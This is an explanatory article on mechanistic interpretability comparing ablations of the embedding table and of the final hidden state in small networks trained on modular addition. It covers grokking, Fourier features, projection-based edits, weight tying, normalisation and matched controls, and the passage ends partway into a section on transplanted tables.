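# Interventions on the embedding table and on the final hidden state as evidence of where a network keeps its task features

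## What are the embedding table, the final hidden state and a task feature?

A neural network that works with symbols first turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers transform these vectors, and a last step turns one of them into a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from their inner workings, want to know which patterns in the vectors matter for the prediction and where in the network they are. To find out, researchers often delete a pattern at one place and measure how much worse the predictions become.

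Almost every language model has an embedding table, which supplies a vector for each input symbol, and a final hidden state, the vector from which the network computes its output. This makes them natural places to look for a pattern the network uses. Deleting a pattern from either one can ruin the predictions, but the two results support different conclusions about where the pattern is. Most of the evidence on this difference comes from small networks that do a single kind of arithmetic, because researchers can write their patterns as formulas.

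### One input, from lookup to answer

The arithmetic is modular addition. Given a and b, the network must predict the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, and five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2. With p = 113, a common choice in experiments, there are 113² = 12,769 pairs (a, b), few enough to check every one. The network receives the numbers as abstract symbols without digits, called tokens, so nothing in the token for 7 indicates that it follows 6. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grokking* that such a network has to learn everything about the symbols from how they interact in the examples.

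In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on this task with p = 113. The model has one layer and takes input of the form "a b =".

The embedding table E holds one row of 128 learned numbers for each token. The network first copies the rows for a, b and "=", then adds to each a learned vector that marks the token's position. At this stage, the vector for a depends only on a.

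Attention then moves information about a and b to the "=" position, where the network produces its answer. Each of four attention heads assigns weights to the three positions, mixes their linearly transformed vectors in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the vector at "=". In the trained network, each head gives the "=" position only 0.1% to 0.4% of the weight, so nearly all of the mixture comes from a and b.

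Next comes the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which works on the vector at "=" and on nothing else. It forms 512 weighted sums of that vector's entries, sets the negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU), and maps the 512 results, the neuron activations, back to 128 numbers. If x is the vector at "=" after attention, the network ends up with

h = x + W_out · ReLU(W_in · x)

This h is the final hidden state. It has 128 entries, like a row of the embedding table, but it depends on the pair (a, b) rather than on a single token.

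The readout, or unembedding, is a matrix that turns h into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. Here the readout has its own weights. Some models, including those Yang (2026) studied in *Where Grokking Happens*, reuse the embedding table as the readout, so any edit to the shared matrix changes both how the network embeds its inputs and how it computes the logits.

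### Memorising first, generalising later

A network can get its training examples right either by working as a lookup network, which recognises each pair separately and outputs the stored answer, or by computing a rule that covers all pairs. To distinguish the two, we have to test the network on pairs that were absent from training.

Small networks on this task often go through both stages. Power and colleagues called it grokking when a network generalises long after memorising its training examples. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of all pairs in the training set, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took almost a million steps to reach the same level. They had switched off weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, to show how late the change can come. Delays are usually shorter, and they vary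 widely. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on addition modulo 97. It had memorised its training examples by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on new pairs at step 33,000. Of five runs with that design, one took more than 200,000 steps and one had not generalised after 400,000.

The network changes more gradually than the jump in accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues divided their training run into memorisation (up to epoch 1,400), formation of the general mechanism (to about 9,400) and cleanup (to about 14,000), when weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution. Accuracy on new pairs rises sharply only during cleanup, after the mechanism has formed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration that measuring a network's internals can track such a mechanism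 before it shows in behaviour.

### The Fourier solution

The mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 uses sine and cosine waves. Each wave has a frequency k, a whole number, and w is defined as 2πk/p. As a runs from 0 to p − 1, cos(wa) and sin(wa) go through k full cycles, and together they place the p numbers on a circle. The row for a in the embedding table contains cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies, each along its own direction in the 128-dimensional space. The table had substantial weight on six of the 56 distinct frequencies possible for p = 113.

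The middle of the network combines the waves of a and b by the school identities for adding angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

We can check this by hand on a clock face. With p = 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30°, so a = 5 is at 150° and b = 9 is at 270°. Their cosines are −0.866 and 0, and their sines are 0.5 and −1. The first identity gives (−0.866)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5, and the second gives (0.5)(0) + (−0.866)(−1) = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. Taking the remainder needs no separate step because angles repeat every 360°.

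The readout then scores every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. On the clock, candidate 2 scores 1, candidate 3 scores 0.866 and candidate 8 scores −1. A linear readout can compute this score because the same identities split it into cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so they can serve as the readout's weights.

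One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. At frequency 14 with p = 113, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the right answer. The network added the scores at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

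Nanda and colleagues supported this account with direct measurements. The logits depend on ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted wave in a + b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the activations. The predicted formula for the logits accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

Later work has kept the first and last steps of this account and revised the middle. The identities require products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which adding table rows cannot produce. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to attention, where weights that depend on a and b multiply vectors that carry waves in a and b. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. In the networks they examined, each first-layer neuron receives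 roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), a wave in a plus a wave in b with no product, and they conclude that finished waves in a + b do not naturally occur straight after attention. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found the same form almost exactly in a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. On this view, the products first arise at the ReLU.

How a neuron can turn a plain sum into products is easy to see if one replaces the ReLU by squaring, as theorists often do:

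(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The wanted term cos(x + y) appears alongside unwanted ones. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) calculate in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that even in an ideal network of this kind, only two fifths of the variation in the hidden activations depends on a + b alone. The rest depends on a − b, 2a and 2b. Having many neurons makes up for this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that neurons of the same frequency spread their phases φ evenly around the circle, and that each neuron's output weights have twice the phase of its input weights. When the output layer adds the neurons up, the wanted terms line up and much of the remainder cancels.

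Sines and cosines are an idealisation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights of networks made only of an MLP are closer to square waves, which jump between two values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rival accounts of the middle layers are all versions of one more abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the right answer is the one candidate all the groups share.

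### Two things with one name

A task feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input and that helps solve the task. In modular addition, people use "Fourier features" for both the waves in the embedding table and the waves in the final hidden state, although these are different functions even when they have the same frequency.

The embedding table holds token features of the form cos(wa), which depend on one number, a. The final hidden state holds sum features of the form cos(w(a + b)), which depend only on the sum of the two numbers. A row of the table cannot contain a sum feature because the network looks it up using only one of the numbers.

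*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) separates the two by treating each internal quantity as a function on the grid of all pairs (a, b). It splits each function into six families: a constant, patterns in a only, patterns in b only, patterns in the sum (the addition family), patterns in the difference, and other interactions. For p = 113, the space of these functions has 12,769 dimensions. The constant takes up one, the next four families take up 112 each, and other interactions take up the remaining 12,320.

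The families do not overlap. When a runs through all its values and b adjusts to keep the sum fixed, cos(wa) goes through whole cycles and averages to zero, so a token wave has no component in the addition family. A researcher who finds frequency 35 in both the table and the final hidden state has found two different patterns, and most of what the network does is compute the second from the first.

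The same division also appears in networks other than transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies networks that generate images of the answer, and finds waves of the individual operands at the attention step and products of those waves in the feed-forward layer that follows.

### Four meanings of "the feature lives here"

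Someone who says a feature is located at some place in a network may mean that it can be read out there, that the network uses it there, that the network first computes it there, or that it exists nowhere else. Each of these claims can be true while others are false.

Reading a quantity out of the network is the weakest test. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to recover the quantity from the internal vectors. Yang did this for the sum in two-layer transformers that add modulo 47, and compared checkpoints from before and after generalisation with control networks that never generalised. The sum had become easier to read at the first attention step, at the MLP beside it, in the state after the first layer and, by the widest margin, in the final hidden state. Yang notes that these four results do not establish an order of computation.

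A network can contain a feature without making much use of it. The embedding table in Nanda and colleagues' network had six strong frequencies, but the later parts made significant use of only five, and the sixth hardly affected the answer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* describes a starker case, in which heavy noise in the training labels kept networks at 0.40% accuracy. An idealised network built from the phases extracted from their weights reached 95.8%, which showed that the weights still contained the wave pattern.

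To show that a feature is first computed at some point in a network, we need to compare the activations before and after that point. Exoo and colleagues trained probes before and after their network's last MLP, and only the probes after it could predict the output. The information that determines a + b is already present at "=" once attention has brought both numbers there, so "computed" here means that the MLP puts this information into a form that a linear readout can use.

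The strongest claim is that only one part of a network holds a feature, and it seldom holds up. Yang replaced the outputs of the embedding, the attention steps and the MLPs with their averages, in every combination, to measure how much each contributed to the improvement on new pairs that came with grokking. Embeddings accounted for 0.99 bits per example, attention for 1.01 and the MLPs for 0.85. All three contributions were positive in each of the 12 pairs of runs, so grokking in these networks did not take place in a single part. Yang also warns that a part can matter a great deal in the finished network without being the part whose role changed when the network began to generalise.

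Saying that a network uses a pattern can mean that the pattern is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, or both. A pattern is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else at that place in the network is removed. Nanda and colleagues tested both properties for the ten directions in the MLP's activations by measuring the loss, the penalty that training minimises. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When they kept only the ten directions, the loss fell to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, slightly better than the intact network. When they removed the ten and kept the rest, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The ten directions are therefore both necessary and sufficient at that place in the network.

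A component often has one of these properties without the other. If a network carries two working copies of a feature, each copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary. The whole embedding table is necessary for any answer, but it isn't sufficient without the layers that follow. Whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient can also depend on the measure used. In the formula for h, the vector x reaches the readout directly as well as through the MLP. When Nanda and colleagues set that direct contribution to zero, the loss almost quadrupled, to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, but the accuracy did not change.

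## How are the two interventions carried out?

A researcher can isolate a pattern in a vector with a projection, a matrix P that keeps the vector's components along chosen directions and sets the rest to zero. PX is the part of X along those directions, so removing the pattern leaves X − PX, and retaining only the pattern leaves PX. X can be the embedding table, one final hidden state or a stack of final hidden states from many inputs.

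### Editing the table

Read from top to bottom, each column of the embedding table E is a function of the token's number, so it can contain waves. A filter along the token axis removes chosen frequencies from every column:

E′ = E − P E

For a single frequency k and odd p, the entry of P in row n and column m is (2/p) cos(2πk(n − m)/p).

Take p = 5 and a column with a strong wave of frequency 1 and a weak one of frequency 2:

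e(n) = 2 cos(2πn/5) + 0.5 cos(4πn/5)

Its entries are 2.5, 0.21, −1.46, −1.46 and 0.21. To find the frequency-1 part at token 0, we multiply the five entries by cos(2πm/5), add them up and multiply by 2/5. This gives 2.0, which we subtract from 2.5 to leave 0.5. Repeating this for the other tokens turns the column into 0.5, −0.40, 0.15, 0.15 and −0.40, which is the frequency-2 wave alone. The column's energy, the sum of its squared entries, drops from 10.625 to 0.625, so removing one of the two frequencies deletes 94% of it.

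Each new entry depends on all five old ones, so the researcher must know which number each token stands for and in what order the numbers form waves. Counting order works for addition but not for every task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. A single row of its embedding table shows no visible structure, and the columns are close to sine waves only when the nonzero numbers are listed as successive powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on), so a filter in counting order would miss these waves.

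Only some rows of a language model's embedding table have a natural order. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) took the rows for the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL and Fourier-transformed each column. Waves that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers stood out.

The other way to edit the table is to remove directions:

E′ = E(I − Q)

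I is the identity matrix, and Q projects onto directions in the embedding space. Because Q multiplies from the right, it acts on each row separately, and the order of the tokens no longer matters. But the researcher has to know the directions. To find the direction along which the table stores the cosine of frequency k, they multiply each row n by cos(2πkn/p) and add up the results. Doing the same with sines gives a second direction.

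Removing both directions always removes frequency k, but it also removes any part of other frequencies that lies along those directions. The one-column example is the extreme case, because it has only one direction and removing it leaves five zeros, whereas the filter left the frequency-2 wave intact. The two edits have nearly the same effect when each wave has its own directions, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues.

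### Editing the final hidden state

The basic edit of a final hidden state h also removes directions, but it usually puts an average in their place:

h′ = h − Q(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean final state over a separate set of inputs. The intervention replaces the components of h along the chosen directions with those of μ, so they are the same for every input, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) applied this edit to ten language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. He computed μ from 512 documents and measured the effects on 1,024 others. He ranked the readout's singular directions by how strongly the readout amplifies them, divided them into twenty bands of equal size, and edited one band at a time.

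Replacing the component with its mean, rather than with zero, avoids shifting the logits by the same amount for every input. If W is the readout matrix and no normalisation is applied between the edit and the readout, the edit changes the logits by exactly −WQ(h − μ), which averages to zero over the inputs used to compute μ. Setting the component to zero would add a constant shift of −WQμ, which can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of the networks that Janati and colleagues studied, a single training update to the readout, multiplied by the mean state, produced a shared offset that alone cut test accuracy from 100% to 0.93%.

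A researcher can also define Q by frequency, through the readout. Zhou and colleagues replaced a vector x by the closest vector y that satisfies

B F W y = 0

W turns y into a score for each number, F splits the scores into waves of different frequencies over the numbers, and B selects the frequencies to delete. The edit needs only the readout's weights and the order of the answers. In a GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition, which had an accuracy of 99.74%, removing the low frequencies from the outputs of all attention and MLP modules cut accuracy to 5.94%, and removing the high frequencies cut it to 27.08%. The same edit also works on a final hidden state.

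A filter across inputs looks similar on paper but is a different operation. The researcher runs the network on all p² pairs, stacks the final states as the rows of a matrix H, and computes

H′ = H − P H

This P acts on the inputs. Janati and colleagues build it from a two-dimensional Fourier transform over a and b, which lets them remove or keep whole families of patterns, and they always keep the constant. For the addition family the result has a simple form. Let m(s) be the average state over all pairs whose sum is s, and m the average over all pairs. Removal then gives

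h′(a, b) = h(a, b) − m(a + b) + m

and retention gives h′(a, b) = m(a + b). With p = 5, the retained state for (1, 1) is the average of the states for (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). The edited state of one input therefore contains the states of others, and because the filter groups inputs by their correct answer, it can supply that answer itself.

Patching replaces the average μ with the state that the network computes on one other input, the source:

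h′ = h + Q(h_source − h)

If Q covers the whole space, h′ is the source's state. At the final position, this full patch always produces the source's answer because only the readout follows, so only partial patches are informative there. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports partial patches at inner layers of TabPFN, a transformer that takes a dataset as input and predicts new points in it. Patching the few directions most closely tied to a signal's frequency moved the prediction towards the source signal. Patching random or unrelated directions changed the prediction meaningfully only when it covered more than 100 of the 192 dimensions.

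### What comes after the edit

Editing a token's embedding in the table changes every occurrence of that token. For the input "7 7 =", it changes both operands, and in a language model it changes the 7 in a date as well as the 7 in a sum. To edit only one operand, a researcher has to change the vector at that position after the lookup.

If a network has a separate embedding table for each input, the filter should be applied to every table. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained an MLP to add modulo 31, with each number given as a one-hot vector of length 31. The first layer's weights therefore act as two tables, one for a and one for b, and the team filtered both in the same way. In a transformer that reads "a b =", the filter should skip the row for "=", because "=" is not a number.

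The changed vectors then pass through every layer. They alter both the attention weights and the vectors that attention mixes, and they can push neurons across the ReLU threshold. Later layers may amplify the damage or partly compensate for it. No simple formula gives the change in the logits, and the final accuracy alone does not show which layer failed. To find that layer, a researcher needs restoration, which puts undamaged values back at a later part of the network.

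An edit to the final hidden state changes one position, and only the readout comes after it. Xu chose this site partly because nothing downstream can compensate for a change. When a language model continues writing, later positions do not attend to the edited state, because it comes after the last attention step. The edit affects them only if it changes the token that the model writes.

#### When table and readout share their weights

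Many language models use the same matrix for the embedding table and the output layer, which is called weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the families that tie their weights, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2 among the larger models that don't. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their weights and those with 8 billion or more don't. Networks trained only on modular arithmetic often have separate matrices, like the transformer in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025).

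With shared weights, the logits are z = E h, and a token-axis filter on E changes them to

(I − P) E h = z − P z

The edit thus removes frequency k from the scores as a function of the candidate answer c. In the Fourier solution, those scores are made of waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so removing all the frequencies that the network uses would flatten the scores and reduce accuracy to chance, even if every input vector stayed intact. Removing directions has the same problem, because deleting those directions from the final hidden state also gives E(I − Q)h. In a tied model, a table edit is therefore partly a final-state edit.

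The researcher should untie the weights before editing, by making two copies of the matrix and checking that the network's outputs are unchanged. Editing only the copy used for the lookup then measures the effect through the lookup, and a second run with only the readout's copy edited measures the effect through the readout.

Untying a finished model doesn't undo the effects of tying during training. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the language model OLMo-1B. After a linear alignment, token vectors in the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with those in the untied output matrix, but only 0.525 with those in the untied input matrix. They attribute this to the training signal from the output side, which dominates the shared matrix early in training. A wave in a tied table may therefore exist because it helps to score answers, whether or not the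 early layers use it.

#### Normalisation

Most language models rescale a vector before each attention step, each MLP and the readout. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; LayerNorm first subtracts their mean. Removing a band shortens the vector, so the next normalisation scales up what remains, and an edit meant to delete one pattern also magnifies the others. If the band held 94% of the energy, the rest becomes about four times as large.

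At the final hidden state, a researcher can control for this. Xu kept the scale at its value for the unedited input, so that only the chosen band changed, and then repeated the comparison with the scale recomputed, as the model would do. His main result held in both versions. The same control takes more work after a table edit, because every layer has its own scales to hold fixed. Nanda and colleagues' network and most of those trained by Janati and colleagues have no normalisation, which makes edits to them easier to interpret but less like edits to a language model.

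Normalisation is not linear, so it also matters whether the edit comes before or after it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that a small error of placement can mislead badly. Huang switched off each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small in two ways. The correct method zeroed a head's output before the model mixed the heads together. The faulty method, which he had found in existing code, zeroed an equally large slice after the mixing. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and no head ranked in the top five by both methods.

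### Matched controls

Almost any large enough edit damages a network, so a researcher who wants to attribute the damage to a particular pattern has to show that a comparable edit elsewhere does less damage.

The simplest control removes a random band with the same number of dimensions. Sager and colleagues did this with the 15 frequencies available at p = 31. They ranked the frequencies by their share of the first layer's weights, without using any data, and compared the strongest with random selections, averaging over 20 draws for each of five networks.

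| Test accuracy in Sager and colleagues' standard networks | 2 frequencies | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest removed | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Random removed | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Strongest retained | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random retained | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The strongest frequencies matter more in every column, but the control has two weaknesses. A random choice of eight out of 15 frequencies includes, on average, more than four of the eight strongest, so the random edits do more harm than edits to irrelevant frequencies would, and the measured difference is too small. The second weakness may inflate the difference, because the strongest frequencies hold the most energy by definition. Removing them is a bigger edit, and some of the extra damage may come from its size alone.

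In the example with p = 5, the only control of equal rank is to remove frequency 2, which deletes 6% of the energy instead of 94%. Energy can be just as concentrated in trained transformers. Manir and Rupa found 98.5% of the embedding table's energy in five frequencies (counting the constant as one), so any five others hold at most 1.5% between them, and a control that matches only the rank removes very little of the table's energy.

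One way to match energy is to rescale the control. Removing frequency 1 from the example column changes it by a vector four times as long as removing frequency 2 does. We could make the lengths equal by subtracting the frequency-2 wave four times, but this turns 0.5 cos(4πn/5) into −1.5 cos(4πn/5), a stronger wave with the opposite sign. The control then changes the column as much as the main edit does, but it no longer removes the frequency. Shrinking the main edit to a quarter of its size avoids this, but then tests only a partial removal. The choice is easier with many dimensions, because a random band usually overlaps with most patterns.

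For each document, Xu used eight random subspaces as controls and rescaled the change in each to match the length of the change in the band under test. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), which concerns tokens that attract an outsized share of attention, also scales its random edits to the size of the targeted one. Janati and colleagues kept the energy of the addition family exactly the same and changed only its arrangement, so loss of energy cannot explain the drops in accuracy they found. Accuracy fell to 2.64% when they moved the energy to other frequencies, and to between 0.19% and 0.78% when they shuffled the phases (chance is 0.885%).

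Changes of equal length can still differ in their effect. Xu found that changes along the directions the readout amplifies least moved the logits less than random changes of the same length. Yet in every model, the changes along those directions altered the predicted probabilities several times as much as the random ones did, because the few most plausible tokens differ along those directions. Researchers should therefore say whether a control matches the edit in rank, length or effect on the logits.

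If a researcher tries many bands and reports the most damaging one, some of its measured effect will be luck. Huang selected five heads on one half of his examples and measured their effect on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers. However, the selected heads' extra effect on the copying task, compared with an arithmetic control task, was not clearly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun).

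### States unlike any seen in training

After an edit, a network may receive vectors unlike any it received in training, and it can fail for that reason alone. Huang notes this problem with setting a head's output to zero, and it may also affect the filtered table in the p = 5 example. Filtering reduces the difference between tokens 0 and 2 in that column from almost 4 to 0.35, and no layer learned to work with differences that small.

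Replacing a component with its mean keeps it at a typical size, but the resulting state may still be one the network never produces, because it combines an average component in one band with input-specific components in all the others. Patching the whole state avoids this problem because the network does produce the source's state on some input. However, the patch also brings in the source's own information.

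Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, separated the effect of disrupting a model's state from the effect of transferring information into it. Their task is to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has occurred only once. If Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone, the correct continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the language model Pythia 160M gives the repeated name a logit 0.753 higher than the correct one. The researchers replaced the model's inner state at the second "John", over three middle layers, with the state from a sentence that had a third name there. This put the correct name ahead by 0.200. Random vectors of the same length put it ahead by 0.167, so nearly all of the effect came from destroying the old state rather than from the new name. Without this comparison, the first result could have been mistaken for an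 effect of the new name. For a later test, they replaced the outputs of chosen heads with averages over separate prompts, so that the replacement carried no single name.

### Floor effects

Accuracy cannot fall much below chance, which is 3.2% in Sager and colleagues' networks. Removing the ten strongest frequencies leaves an accuracy of 2%, and so does removing the 12 strongest, so we cannot tell from accuracy whether the last two mattered. For the same reason, if editing the embedding table has already brought a network down to chance, a researcher cannot tell from accuracy whether a second edit, to the final hidden state, would do further harm.

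Accuracy can also miss an edit's effect when it starts near its maximum or minimum. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying problems right, and editing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. Its accuracy on his arithmetic problems was 0.0%, so no edit could lower it. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change in both cases, and he used it to select the heads. In modular addition, loss also shows changes that accuracy misses, and it distinguishes a network that is guessing from one that is confidently wrong. Nanda and colleagues measured a loss above that of uniform guessing after removing their ten directions, which means that the damaged network was confidently wrong on some inputs.

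A researcher can also remove only a fraction α of the band, with E′ = E − αPE or h′ = h − αQ(h − μ), and raise α from 0 to 1. Performance may fall at very different rates for two bands as α rises, even if removing either one completely reduces it to chance.

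## What can an intervention on the embedding table prove?

Suppose that deleting a band of frequencies from a trained network's embedding table reduces accuracy on held-out pairs (those absent from training) to chance, while deleting random bands of the same size and energy does little harm. The trained layers, with their present weights, then need that band as input to produce the right answers. If accuracy stays high when only that band is left in the table, the layers can also do without the rest.

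This is the strongest conclusion a table edit can support, and it applies only to one set of trained weights. Another network trained on the same task may rely on different frequencies.

The test has to use held-out pairs. Even a lookup network needs its embedding table to tell the tokens apart, so a large edit would lower its accuracy on the training pairs. Its accuracy on held-out pairs is at chance before the edit, so the edit can't lower it.

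### Where the structure comes from

In a table of independent random numbers, no frequency is expected to have more energy than another. For example, the MLP that Sager and colleagues trained to add modulo 31 starts with 512 columns of random weights in its first layer, 256 for each operand. Before training, the 15 frequencies have almost equal shares of the energy, and the strongest would typically exceed the average by about 8%. If a few frequencies matter far more than the others after training, training caused the difference.

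Removing frequencies from the embedding table does not show whether training changed the table or only the layers that read it. With 113 tokens and 128 columns, even a random table contains every wave along some direction, because its rows are linearly independent. Later layers could learn to pick out five of these waves. Deleting those five from the table would then ruin the predictions, even if the table still had its initial random values. To locate the structure in the table, a researcher also has to show that the important frequencies are unusually strong there. In the diffusion model of *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, the early embedding layer does not yet concentrate on the frequencies that the arithmetic uses.

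A strong band can also come from something other than the task. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes networks that learned modular arithmetic from examples in a fixed order. In one, the embedding weights formed a harmonic series on frequency 101, which the order of the examples had determined. In another, trained in a fixed random order, the strongest embedding frequency settled at 2,205 by epoch 7. Both networks learned periodic structure, but the task alone did not determine these frequencies.

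Failing to find a small band of important frequencies proves little. He et al. trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron used a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 that exist for this modulus. If a network uses every frequency about equally, removing a chosen few does no more damage than removing a random few, even though its weights are as orderly as those of a network that uses only five frequencies.

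### Removal and retention modulo 31

The first-layer weights that Sager and colleagues filtered act as two embedding tables, one for each operand. Unlike a transformer's embedding table, they feed directly into the ReLU, with one column per neuron. If a neuron responds only to frequency k, removing k from both tables disables it by giving it the same input for every pair of operands. The edit therefore deletes an input wave and also disables the neurons that compute with it, and the test cannot separate these two effects. They overlap largely but not completely, since the average neuron in the standard networks has 67% of its input power at its strongest frequency.

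Sager and colleagues first compared two learning rules, which turn errors into weight changes. One was ordinary backpropagation with the Adam optimiser. The other was deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards the right answer during training and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. They kept only the strongest frequencies and counted how many a network needed to recover 95% of its full test accuracy. On average, networks needed 6.7 of 15 frequencies with backpropagation and 9.3 with feedback control.

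This comparison had no random control. A second experiment added one and compared the standard rule with a variant called credit equalisation, which rescales the gradients so that every first-layer neuron receives a learning signal of the same size. The variant spreads the computation over more neurons, an effective 254 of the 256 by the paper's measure, compared with 154 under the standard rule.

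| Test accuracy with credit equalisation | 2 frequencies | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest removed | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Random removed | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Strongest retained | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Random retained | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Removing the strongest frequencies reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, and keeping the strongest preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones. This held for both rules, in all five networks and for every band size from 2 to 14, so the dependence on the strongest frequencies is well established. It is weaker with credit equalisation, where removing the eight strongest frequencies left an accuracy of 23%, compared with 6% in the standard networks.

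Neither result fits the ideal case in which random removal is harmless. Removing eight random frequencies from a standard network more than halved its accuracy, partly because the random eight overlap with the strongest eight and partly because these networks use about half of the available frequencies. Removing eight frequencies is the same edit as keeping the other seven. Keeping only the seven weakest frequencies gives a standard network 6% accuracy, barely above chance, whereas keeping seven random ones gives it 44%.

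The claims one can make about the band also depend on its size. In the standard networks, the two strongest frequencies are neither necessary (83% without them) nor sufficient (23% with them alone). The eight strongest are nearly both (6% without them, 97% with them alone). A researcher who tested only the top two might wrongly conclude that the leading frequencies hardly matter.

### One band, several algorithms

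We can know that a network needs cos(wa) and sin(wa) without knowing how it uses them. Subtraction needs the same token waves as addition but combines them differently, so we cannot tell from the band alone whether a network adds or subtracts.

Networks that add correctly can also differ in their method. Researchers call the Fourier solution the clock algorithm. A known alternative, the pizza algorithm, multiplies each score by a factor that depends on the difference between the operands:

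|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The clock and pizza algorithms both start from waves in a and b, and neither works at frequency k if the embedding table lacks that frequency. Sager and colleagues had to examine the logits to tell them apart, and a simple fit to the logits was not enough, because the clock formula accounts for 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores and the pizza formula for 81% in artificial clock scores.

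Two other measurements, neither of which involved editing the embedding table, did distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms. The first was how much adding pizza terms to the clock formula improved the explained variance. The improvement was at most 0.12 percentage points in any trained network, compared with 19 points on artificial pizza scores. The second was how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a share of its total variation. This share was between 0.976 and 0.990, whereas earlier work had found 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network.

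A table edit also doesn't show where in the network the computation takes place. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes recover precise number information from the input embeddings of language models, and that the attention heads of Llama 3 1B become active on arithmetic only in the later layers. Removing the number waves from that model's table would remove the late heads' input, but the errors would look the same if the first layer did all the arithmetic.

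### Transplanted tables

A researcher can copy a trained embedding table into an untrained network and train the remaining weights, rather than damage a finished network. This measures how useful the table is as a starting point for learning.

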